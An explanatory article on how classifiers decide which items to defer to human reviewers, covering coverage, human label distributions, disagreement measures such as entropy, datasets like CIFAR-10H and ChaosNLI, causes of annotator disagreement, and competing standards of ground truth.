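# Using Human Label Distributions to Decide Which Items a Classifier Sends to Human Review

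## What does it mean to route an item to a human reviewer?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs into cat, dog and deer, or posts into allowed and forbidden. Many organisations let a classifier decide most of their items and have people decide the rest. Routing is the choice of which items go to people. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish breast-screening trial of 31,301 women, mammograms that software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read each of the others with the software's support. According to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's Attorney General, the company automatically removes a video when its system has high confidence that the video breaks the rules, and sends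 other suspected violations to its safety teams.

Most datasets store one answer for each item, but some store how many people chose each class. The items on which people split seem to need human review most, but they are also the ones on which a single reviewer is least reliable, and the system often sends an item to only one person. If ten people split seven to three over a photograph, an eleventh has a fair chance of siding with the three.

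### Classifier, router and coverage

For each item, a classifier gives every class a *predicted probability* between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. People often use that highest probability to measure confidence, and the spread of probabilities across all classes to measure *model uncertainty*. For example, a classifier is confident if it gives cat 0.98, but uncertain if it gives cat 0.4, dog 0.35 and deer 0.25.

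*Deferral* means handing an item to a human reviewer instead of letting the model decide it, and the *router* is the rule or trained component that decides whether to defer, and to whom. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example in which one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. In mathematical work, the router is a function that takes an item and returns 0 (the classifier decides) or 1 (a person decides). Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) call this function a "rejector" in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) calls it a "triage policy" and mentions a common version that defers the items on which the model has low confidence.

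Low confidence is only one reason to send an item to a human. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed using it for mammograms, so that software handles high-certainty assessments automatically and refers the rest to a radiologist. The Spanish trial routed exams by risk. An exam that the software classified as cancer with high confidence still went to two radiologists, because only exams rated low-risk skipped their review. TikTok may also send a video to moderators just because many people have watched it.

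*Coverage* is the share of items that the model decides without a reviewer. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* puts it at about two-thirds for the Spanish trial. Coverage was much lower in the study described in Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy*. The software decided only the exams on which its prediction was certain, about 38%, and radiologists read the rest. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. That is a share of the content that broke the rules, not of everything users uploaded, so it doesn't measure coverage.

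Coverage also doesn't measure how good the decisions are. In the Spanish trial, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than under standard double reading of the same women's exams, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, was 14.8% higher, and the trial did not show that it was no worse than under double reading. The extra cancers must have been found in the exams that people read with the software's support, because the software filed the unread, low-risk exams as normal.

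The system that Applied Radiology describes nearly matched double reading, with 6.6 cancers detected per 1,000 exams compared with 6.7, and 23.7 recalls compared with 23.9. Its software distinguished cancers from healthy exams better when it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 overall. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without.) That gap is the reason to route exams by uncertainty. Younger women with denser breasts fell into the uncertain group more often, so the deferred exams were not a random sample of patients.

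### Annotators and reviewers

Such a system uses human judgement at two points. An *annotator* labels items for a dataset, often long before the system goes into use. A *reviewer* receives an item from the system and makes the decision about it.

Most projects reduce the annotators' work to a *hard label*, a single class for each item. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) survey the ways of doing this in *Learning from Disagreement*. In the simplest, one expert labels everything. Larger projects typically collect two or three expert labels per item and then settle on one, or they buy cheaper labels from an online crowd and combine them by majority vote or with a statistical model of the annotators' mistakes. All of these methods assume that each item has one correct answer, which Uma and colleagues regard as an idealisation at best. In their examples from LabelMe, a collection of photographs,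 more than one label is reasonable. For one street scene the official label is "inside city"; one annotator chose that and two chose "tall building". For another the official label is "street", but every annotator chose "inside city".

A *label distribution* is the share of annotators who chose each class for one item. Developers can train a classifier to reproduce this distribution instead of the hard label, in which case the distribution is called a *soft label*.

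The reviewer comes after the annotators and often works alone. At Meta, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to evaluate individually (*How review teams work*). A reviewer may have different training or instructions from the annotators, or more information. In an example from Charusaie and colleagues, a radiologist may have the patient's medical records while the classifier has only the X-ray. They also point out that the label in a dataset may be a majority vote of several people, but a system that defers to one particular expert needs that expert's own answers, and no expert can label the whole dataset. So it takes an assumption about how similar reviewers and annotators are to infer from the annotators' votes the *reviewer accuracy*, which is the probability that a given reviewer labels a given item correctly.

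### Ten votes on one photograph

Suppose ten annotators label a blurry photograph using the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Seven choose cat, two choose dog and one chooses deer. The majority vote gives the hard label cat. The label distribution is 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for deer and 0 for the other seven classes.

*Human disagreement* is the spread of this distribution, and there are two common ways to put a number on it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, use the chance that two random draws from the votes differ. Both draws are cat with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are dog with probability 0.04, and both are deer with probability 0.01. The rest is disagreement:

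D = 1 − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − 0.49 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.46

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose class i. This calculation allows the same vote to be drawn twice. If the two votes must come from different people, 23 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten annotators disagree, which is 0.51. The difference between the two results shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

The other measure is entropy, which comes from information theory:

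H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural, and classes that nobody chose add nothing to the entropy. With K classes, the largest possible entropy is ln K, which occurs when the votes spread evenly over all of them. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, therefore divide the entropy by ln K, so that 0 means a unanimous vote and 1 means an even spread. For ten classes, ln K is 2.30, so the photograph scores 0.80 / 2.30 = 0.35.

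A few other ways for ten votes to fall help to show how the numbers behave.

| Votes | Chance that two draws differ | Entropy (nats) | Entropy divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for one class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 1 for each of ten classes | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

The two measures can rank items differently. An item split evenly between two classes is more divided than the cat photograph by the two-draw measure but less divided by entropy, because entropy gives more weight to a class with few votes. A router that defers the hundred most divided items could therefore pick a somewhat different hundred depending on the measure. Either way, the cat photograph is a *contested item*, one on which a substantial share of annotators chose a different class from the majority.

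If reviewers behaved like a large pool of annotators who voted in these proportions, a single reviewer would have a 0.7 chance of giving the majority's answer, and a second reviewer would have a 0.46 chance (the two-draw figure) of disagreeing with the first.

Singh and Pakrashi apply the same entropy formula to a classifier's predicted probabilities, which puts model uncertainty and human disagreement on one scale. Suppose a classifier gives the photograph 0.98 for cat and 0.01 each for dog and deer. The entropy of this prediction is 0.11 nats, or 0.05 after the division, compared with 0.35 for the annotators. The two values can differ because the predicted probabilities come from training one model, while the label distribution comes from counting people's votes. If the developers trained the classifier on hard labels, its training data did not include the dissenting votes.

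### A new item arrives without votes

The example uses ten votes that already exist, but a router handles new items that nobody has voted on. Collecting ten votes on each would take far more human work than sending every item to one reviewer, so the system has to predict the label distribution, or at least its spread, from the item itself.

In the clinical problem that Raghu and colleagues describe, doctors have graded many past photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease, and their grades often conflict. A new patient's photograph has no grades yet, and the clinic would like to know whether the patient needs a second doctor's opinion. The model has to estimate from the image alone how much doctors would disagree, while the doctors may also know the patient's history and symptoms. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the gap between an AI's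 score and a person's score. The person's score does not exist until someone reviews the case, so a rule that selects cases by the size of the gap has to estimate the gap from the AI's own scores.

If the estimate is wrong, either the reviewer spends time on a photograph that everyone would have called a cat, or a contested photograph goes through without anyone looking at it. Many systems skip the estimate and defer to a human when the classifier itself is uncertain, which takes little computation to determine. That works only if the classifier's uncertainty is high on the items people disagree about, an assumption that Singh and Pakrashi tested.

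### What routing is for

One aim of routing is to reduce errors. Charusaie and colleagues want a combined system that makes fewer mistakes while using less human effort. They count the system's errors as the classifier's mistakes on the items it keeps plus the person's mistakes on the items the router defers. Suppose the classifier keeps 800 of 1,000 items and gets 5% wrong, while reviewers decide the other 200 and get 10% wrong. The system makes 40 + 20 = 60 errors. If the classifier had also decided those 200 and gotten 25% of them wrong, the total would have been 90. Deferral reduces errors here because the reviewers do better than the classifier on the deferred items, even though their error rate is higher than the classifier's on the items it kept.

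Another aim is to have a person judge the items that people disagree about. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a model that predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it, and they use the predicted disagreement to guide what moderators review. Meta, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), similarly reserves the most nuanced, complex and high-stakes decisions for people, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. This statement of policy is not evidence that people make fewer mistakes on those cases. If half of all annotators find a comment toxic and half do not, there may be no correct answer. A person should then review the comment because somebody should weigh the case and take responsibility for the decision, and counting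 errors cannot show whether the review served that purpose.

The two aims often lead to deferring the same items, but not always. Suppose the blurry photograph really does show a cat and the classifier, at 0.98, is right. A reviewer who resembled the annotators would say cat only seven times in ten, so deferring the photograph would tend to add errors. Someone who wants human judgement on contested items would defer it anyway, and that is a reasonable thing to want for a possibly hateful comment with the same split of votes. Now suppose all ten annotators recognise a truck photographed at an odd angle, but the classifier labels it a ship. Deferring the photograph would remove an error and take only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but a router that selected items only for human disagreement would leave it with the classifier.

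## What do datasets with many labels per item contain?

A router that selects items by human disagreement has to learn from items that several people have already labeled. Datasets that keep these labels differ in how many people labeled each item, who those people were, and whether they record which person gave each label or publish only the totals for each label.

### CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10, the collection in the blurry-cat example, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one label. Of these, 50,000 are for training classifiers and 10,000 are for testing them. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 51 new labels for every test image to create CIFAR-10H. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. People make few mistakes on sharp photographs of clearly different things, so it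 would take a great many labels per photograph to learn anything from those mistakes. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore probably comes from poor image quality, and a reviewer who could see the original photographs at full size might settle many of those cases.

The labels came from 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a training phase, each worker saw 200 images, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels arranged around each image. Workers were told to be fast and accurate but had no time limit. The job took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50.

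To catch careless workers, Peterson and colleagues showed an obvious image every 20 trials, so each person had ten checks. They dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of the checks right. The remaining 2,557 workers gave 200 labels each, which accounts for all 511,400 labels in the published dataset. Each image has between 47 and 63 labels.

The 50,000 training images have only their original hard label, so training a classifier on these label distributions requires using test images. Peterson and colleagues trained on 9,000 test images at a time and used the original training images as one of their test sets. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* points out the same gap and introduces CIFAR-10N, which adds new human labels to the CIFAR-10 training images.

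### Faces, sentences, galaxies and comments

FER+ contains about 35,700 greyscale photographs of faces, each with votes for eight expressions: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and contempt. According to Singh and Pakrashi, each face has three to ten labels after annotators who failed attention checks are excluded. The published file gives the number of votes for each expression but no annotator identities. It covers the 28,558 training images as well as the validation and test images, so developers can train on label distributions and keep the test set for evaluation. Singh and Pakrashi describe the ambiguity in FER+ as subjective, because people from different cultures read emotion differently. A larger photograph would not settle whether a face shows sadness or contempt, although it might help annotators identify a blurred object such as a cat.

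ChaosNLI has the most votes per item of the datasets here, with 100 for each pair of sentences. Annotators decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset gives the total votes for each label.

In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers look at telescope images online and vote on the shape of each galaxy. Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022) note in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* that nobody can trace the labels to individual people, so the dataset shows how much volunteers disagreed about each galaxy but nothing about the volunteers themselves.

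ImageNet-16H contains ordinary photographs in 16 classes, with varying amounts of visual noise added to make them harder to classify. About six people labelled each image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The records include an identifier for each participant.

A widely used toxic-language dataset contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each judged by about ten crowd workers. Each row records one worker's judgement of one comment, along with the worker's identifier. A separate file gives the age group, gender, education and first language of many of the workers. Researchers can therefore check whether disagreement about a comment is random or related to traits such as age, which they couldn't learn from a vote total of six to four.

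### Retinal scans and adjudicated labels

Raghu and colleagues used retinal photographs from a hospital setting, where labels cost far more. Doctors graded each image on a five-point scale, from 1 (no diabetic eye disease) to 5 (the most advanced form). Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist immediately. Most images have one to three grades, and more than 20% of the images have grades on both sides of that threshold.

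Raghu and colleagues also kept a small second set for testing. Its images typically have more than ten grades each, mostly from specialists, who agree with one another more often. Each image also has an *adjudicated label*, one that experts agree on after discussing the item. Three doctors first graded the image separately and then met to settle on one grade.

Two images from the study show how much label distributions can differ. Every doctor gave the first image grade 1, but the doctors' grades for the second spread widely over the scale. When doctors later adjudicated both images through discussion, they settled on grade 1 each time. Several doctors who graded the second image alone had chosen a different grade, so a system that deferred the image to one of them would have recorded that doctor's grade instead of the adjudicated one.

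Hemmer and colleagues used a chest X-ray dataset from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health that includes both each radiologist's own labels and an adjudicated label. This is about the best data available for studying deferral, since it shows how each potential reviewer would have labeled an image and provides a separate answer to check that label against.

| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | Who labelled | Annotator identities |
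|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs, 10 classes | 47 to 63 | Crowd workers | Yes, in the raw data |
| FER+ | About 35,700 faces, 8 expressions | 3 to 10 | Crowd workers | No |
| ChaosNLI | Sentence pairs, 3 classes | 100 | Crowd workers | No |
| Galaxy Zoo | Galaxies, by shape | Varies | Volunteers | No |
| ImageNet-16H | Noisy photographs, 16 classes | About 6 | Crowd workers | Yes |
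| Wikipedia toxicity | Comments | About 10 | Crowd workers | Yes |
| Retinal scans, main set | Photographs, 5 grades | Usually 1 to 3 | Doctors | Not used in the study |
| Retinal scans, adjudicated set | Photographs, 5 grades | Usually more than 10, plus an adjudicated grade | Mostly specialists | Not used in the study |

### How many votes it takes to see a split

The number of labels per item affects which items look contested. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a photograph a cat and 30% would call it a dog, the chance that three independent labels all match is 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. That chance is 0.58 with two labels, about 0.03 with ten, and practically zero with 51. A single label can't show any disagreement. An image in the main retinal set with three matching grades may therefore still be one that doctors disagree about.

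Large numbers of votes have the opposite problem, because accidental errors can break a consensus. If an image is clear but each annotator has a 2% chance of clicking the wrong label, ten annotators would be unanimous 82% of the time, but 51 only 36%. Singh and Pakrashi found that annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of CIFAR-10H images and 28.0% of FER+ test images. FER+ has far fewer votes per image, at most ten, so accidental errors would rarely break a consensus there. People clearly disagree far more about the faces in FER+ than about the photographs in CIFAR-10H.

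A router should therefore treat an item as contested when disagreement exceeds a threshold, rather than whenever the vote isn't unanimous. One dissenting vote in 51 gives a normalised entropy of 0.04, compared with 0.35 for the cat photograph, whose votes split seven, two and one. A threshold chosen on a dataset with 51 votes per item will not carry over to a dataset with three.

### Who cast which vote

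Vote totals are enough to calculate how much people disagree about an item, but not how reliable any one person is. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla label three photographs, and each photograph gets two votes for cat and one for dog. If Carla cast all three dog votes, she may be careless, or she may know something about dogs that the other two don't. If each person voted dog once, the photographs are probably hard. The best choice of reviewer differs between these two cases, even though the totals are the same.

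If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can compare each annotator's answers with an adjudicated label or with the majority of the other annotators. Statistical methods can also score annotators without an adjudicated label. They first treat the majority vote as correct and score each annotator against it. They then recalculate the likely answers, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeat the two steps until the results stop changing. Raghu and colleagues point out that these methods need to know who gave each label, and they designed their own approach to work without that information.

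Hemmer and colleagues give CIFAR-10H as an example of a dataset that provides only a distribution of labels. If that were right, nobody could use it to study individual reviewers. But *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows single CIFAR-10H annotators through their 200 images, using raw data that record each person's answers in order, with response times. The version of the dataset that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes has the same information. Each row holds:

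- the image and its original label
- the label distribution
- the individual labels
- an annotator identifier, a response time and a position in the session for each of those labels.

So the annotators' identities are public, and Hemmer and colleagues' description fits only part of the release. The mistake is easy to make because some tools load only that part. TorchUncertainty's *CIFAR10H* loader, for instance, uses a file of probabilities, which doesn't include names or numbers of annotators.

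Individual records show changes in accuracy that averages hide. Annotators were right 94.9% of the time overall, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* identifies 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images before their accuracy dropped sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered fully. Other annotators stayed accurate on the same images, so the images themselves did not cause these drops.

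The second of those annotators passed nine of the ten attention checks. A check every 20 images can identify someone who clicks at random throughout, but it can easily miss a short lapse. The first annotator passed only six checks, below the 75% cutoff, but the raw data still include that annotator's answers. Anyone who recalculates the label distributions from the raw data has to remove annotators below the cutoff to get the published figures.

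CIFAR-10H identifies who gave each label, but it has too few labels per person to be a good record of individual reviewers. Each person labelled 200 of the 10,000 images, or 2%. For someone who is right 95% of the time, 200 answers are enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about three percentage points. For a single class there are only 20 answers, so one mistake changes the estimate by five points. If the images were assigned at random, any two workers would have only about four images in common, far too few to tell whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

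Hemmer and colleagues' method needs each reviewer's answer on every training item, so the chest X-rays suited it better, even if CIFAR-10H does identify its annotators. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* avoids this requirement by simulating reviewers, who give the correct label with a probability taken from the accuracy curves of three real annotators. This keeps the timing of each annotator's mistakes but loses which images they found hard, which is the information most important for routing.

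### Asking each annotator for probabilities

Collecting 51 votes per item is rarely practical, particularly when the annotators are doctors. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked fewer people for more information. They recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and had them label 1,000 images from CIFAR-10H. They chose 886 of these because the original annotators were especially divided over them. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, has about six people's answers per image.

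Each participant named the most probable class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could also name a second class with its own probability, and they ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. Collins and colleagues turned each answer into a full distribution. If someone gave truck 70% and automobile 20%, 10% was left over. If that person had ruled out everything else except ship and airplane, those two got 5% each. The label distribution for the image is then the average over its M annotators:

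P(k) = (1/M) Σ pₖᵐ

Here pₖᵐ is the probability that annotator m gave to class k. If each annotator puts 100% on a single class, this reduces to class k's share of the votes.

Votes can fail to show doubt that all the annotators share. In an example from Collins and colleagues, every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. They all vote for the first, so the entropy of the votes is zero. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.51 and 0.49, which is about as uncertain as two classes can be. One can correctly predict from the votes that the next reviewer will choose the first class, but the probabilities show that this choice will be close to a guess. A system that defers items only when the votes are split would never send this one to a person. Sending it would probably help little unless the reviewer had better information than the annotators.

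For CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so some of the probabilities may reflect predictions of other people's answers instead of the participants' own doubt.

They also took more care than usual over whom to exclude. They removed people who repeatedly gave impossible answers, such as a probability above 100 or a most likely class that they had also ruled out. People who made just one such error needed 75% agreement with the original CIFAR-10 labels to be kept. The researchers never removed anyone for low agreement alone, because that would assume that the original labels were correct. This seems to me a good general rule for such datasets, because removing people for disagreeing also removes the disagreement the dataset is meant to record.

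The six-person distributions partly resembled the 51-person ones. The correlation between their entropies was 0.60, so ranking images by disagreement would give noticeably different orders for the two sets. Classifiers trained on the two sets performed about equally well.

The method needs fewer people but more total time. A participant took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single click in CIFAR-10H. At those rates, six people take 192 seconds per image, while 51 people clicking once each take about 92. At the wages in the two studies, the probabilities cost roughly 43 cents per image and the votes 38 cents, before any fees. Asking only for the most probable class and its probability would cut the total for six people to an estimated 77 seconds, assuming each part of the answer takes equally long.

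Cost is therefore little reason to prefer probabilities from crowd workers. The case for probabilities is stronger when few people are qualified to label the items, and Collins and colleagues suggest medicine as an example. But they tested the method only on crowd workers sorting images into ten classes, and they doubt that anyone could mark the impossible classes in a task with hundreds of classes.

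## How does a distribution of labels differ from one correct label?

A majority vote discards how much annotators disagreed. This is easy to see in ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 votes for each pair of sentences. Choi (2026) prints several of its pairs in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* In one, annotators had to decide whether it follows from "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 thought that it follows, 26 saw a contradiction and 49 chose neutral, meaning neither. For another pair, about musicians beside a stage, 76 chose neutral. Both pairs get the hard label neutral, although 51 people chose a different label for the first pair and only 24 did for the second. In a third pair, contradiction beats neutral by 48 votes to 45, so the hard label would change if two people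 switched from contradiction to neutral.

The label distribution keeps the size of the minority and the label it preferred, but not the reasons for the votes.

### Why annotators disagree

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They sort annotation problems by cause because each cause needs a different remedy.

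Some annotators make mistakes. The researchers interviewed mostly blamed tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from a few keywords. Training the annotator, giving them feedback or removing them can help, and an attentive reviewer would probably label the affected items correctly.

Vague instructions produce disagreement even among careful people. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". If the instructions don't cover cities that stand for governments, one annotator will label Berlin a location and another an organisation. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) traced the causes of such disagreements about names in three languages. Changes in the guidelines accounted for 80% of disagreements in the English sample and annotator error for 10.5%. The figures were about half and 41.5% in the Danish sample, and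 17% and 67.2% in the Bavarian one. But the cause assigned to a disagreement depends on which guidelines are applied. For example, a disagreement over whether a supermarket named as a destination was a location or an organisation counted as an error in Bavarian but would have counted as a guideline change in English.

Sometimes an item lacks the information needed to label it. Whether a slur is hateful can depend on who wrote it, and the annotator may see only the text. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (Klugmann and Kondermann, 2025) handles this with a "can't solve" option and a disagreement measure that takes it into account. If five people label a photograph "cat" and five choose "can't solve", the photograph scores 0.5 on this measure, although nobody proposed another animal. Without that option, the second five would have had to guess, and the annotators might have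 seemed to disagree about whether the animal was a cat or a dog.

People can also hold different views that are all defensible. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work in which such differences were the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for these cases too. A stricter rule can make people label alike, but they may still disagree about what is offensive.

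Vote counts alone are not enough to tell which of these causes is at work, and a wrong guess can hurt annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large groups of annotators, when the tasks were probably unclear. Clearer instructions do not always resolve disagreement. In research that Uma and colleagues describe, annotators disagreed about parts of speech, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and increasingly detailed guidelines did not remove the hard cases. Contested items are also hard to spot from their grammar. Choi found that features such as negation and words like "most" explain only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across ChaosNLI.

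Asking the same person again can help distinguish a mistake from a settled view. Someone who clicked the wrong button will probably change their answer, whereas someone with a settled view will repeat it. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

### Separating mistakes from valid variation

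Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the *VariErr NLI* dataset by asking four annotators to label 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. Annotators could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who wrote them, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

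In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. One thought that the second sentence follows from the first, and one thought that it contradicts the first. These last two annotators both rejected their own explanations in the second round, so only neutral was left. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction, so that label would have been valid under a rule based on peers' judgements.

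The four annotators gave an average of 1.76 different labels per pair. About 15% of these labels counted as errors under the self-review rule, which left 1.50 per pair. An average of 1.28 labels per pair had an explanation that most of the other annotators accepted. Some of the disagreement therefore came from mistakes, but many pairs still had more than one valid label.

Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after self-review and to 0.69 after peer review. Part of the second rise is automatic, because peer review removes the labels that other people reject. The self-review figures have a weakness too, because annotators saw everyone's explanations while reviewing their own labels. A person who rejected their own label may have changed their mind after reading a good argument. ChaosNLI consists of sentence pairs that had already divided annotators,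 so the 15% is not a typical error rate.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used these data to test a statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. It separates what annotators believe the answer to be from how reliably they express that belief. The label Y that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

The sum μⱼ + δᵢⱼ is the annotator's belief, and the other three terms affect how reliably the label expresses it. Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with remarks that people might find offensive:

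- μⱼ is the interpretation that people share, and δᵢⱼ is one annotator's stable departure from it. Two people with different standards will disagree about "You're being ridiculous" every time someone asks them.
- βⱼ is the item's difficulty. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and the same person may read it differently on two occasions.
- ρᵢ is an annotator's general tendency, such as often missing sarcasm that they would find offensive if they noticed it.
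- σᵢⱼₜ is a lapse on one occasion, for example because the annotator is tired.

These causes are hard to tell apart when each person labels each item only once. Chew and colleagues tried to separate them using the second round of VariErr NLI, by modelling how likely each annotator was to accept each label and explanation. If everyone is aiming at the same answer, most of the variation in acceptance should come from hard items. If people have stable views, it should come mainly from the annotators who wrote the labels and from particular pairs who accept each other's reasoning.

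Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual views better than one shared truth, but the results look more mixed. The variance was 0.94 for items, compared with only 0.02 for the writers of labels and 0.23 for pairs of annotators. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how readily each judge accepted labels in general, and a strict judge and a lenient one can still believe the same answer is correct. With only four annotators, the study is better evidence that several causes operate at once than that any one dominates. Chew and colleagues also warn that people who regularly agree may share a mistaken shortcut, and that two groups who regularly disagree may be experts and novices.

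### Four things that can serve as the truth

Suppose ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a mole. Seven call it harmless and three call it cancer. After discussing it, they agree on cancer as the adjudicated label, but a biopsy then shows that the mole is harmless. A reviewer who said cancer would be right by the adjudicated label and wrong by the majority vote and the biopsy. Under the label distribution, the reviewer's answer would have a 30% share. Measuring reviewer accuracy requires choosing among these standards, and the choice can change which items are worth sending to human review.

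**An outside fact**, such as the biopsy, is the best standard when the question is about that fact. Agreement among people who look at a photograph cannot replace it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), doctors graded retinal photographs for swelling in the centre of the retina by looking for fatty deposits called hard exudates. A proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan that shows the layers of the retina, so the doctors could all have agreed about the deposits and been wrong about the swelling. But outside facts are often expensive or unavailable. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless to everyone, and no laboratory test can show whether a comment is toxic.

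An adjudicated label suits questions that experts can settle by pointing to evidence. Krause and colleagues defend it for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists graded images separately and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had found between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% emerged only through discussion. In a separate group of three ophthalmologists, the majority most often differed from the consensus because the doctors had missed tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%) or because of marks such as dust on the lens (20%). In a discussion, one person who notices such a detail can show it to colleagues who would otherwise outvote them.

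The discussion also exposed a problem with the instructions. Some specialists had been counting deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, but the limit in the protocol was one.

These figures assume that the consensus was right, but it was not checked against an outside test, and a different panel might have reached a different consensus. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), independent radiologists regraded 50 knee X-rays, half originally graded 0 for arthritis and half graded 2 or above. They moved 23 to grade 1, the doubtful grade in between, and five from grade 0 to grade 2 or above. The original grades may have been wrong, or the new panel may have graded more severely. The adjudicators' background can also matter. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on false statements in AI-generated medical text, measured precision, the share of flagged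 errors that the adjudicators confirmed. The human annotators' precision depended on whether medical experts or fact checkers adjudicated, while the precision of a language model doing the same job was the same with both.

**A majority vote** works well if each item has one answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a question with two answers, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and adding annotators would raise that further. More votes do not help if most people make the same mistake, as with the missed bulges.

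Adjudication isn't always worth the extra work. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes over dividing cells in tumours, discussion between the original pathologists and a deciding vote by a third. The total number of marked cells differed by 0.22%, and models trained on the two versions scored 0.790 and 0.791 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Ran Score* (2026) had six radiologists label X-ray reports independently and deliberately used a majority vote without adjudication to preserve the natural variation between readers. Independent voting prevents a senior colleague from swaying the rest, but the majority vote still produces a single label, so preserving the variation requires keeping all six votes.

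The label distribution is the right standard for a question about people, such as how many users would find a comment offensive. Uma and colleagues consider relying on one correct label clearly misguided for inherently subjective tasks, because it puts one person's interpretation above all others. They also trace the slogan "disagreement is signal, not noise" to earlier researchers who considered disagreements useful for training.

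Other researchers defend a single answer. The statistical methods that estimate annotators' accuracy assume that each item has one correct label, which annotators' mistakes obscure. Some researchers would drop heavily disputed items from test sets as bad examples. Even Chew and colleagues think it reasonable to assume one shared truth for recognising objects or handwritten digits. A single label can also be a practical necessity. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were genuinely ambiguous, but their projects required one label. Similarly, a moderator has to either delete a comment or leave it up.

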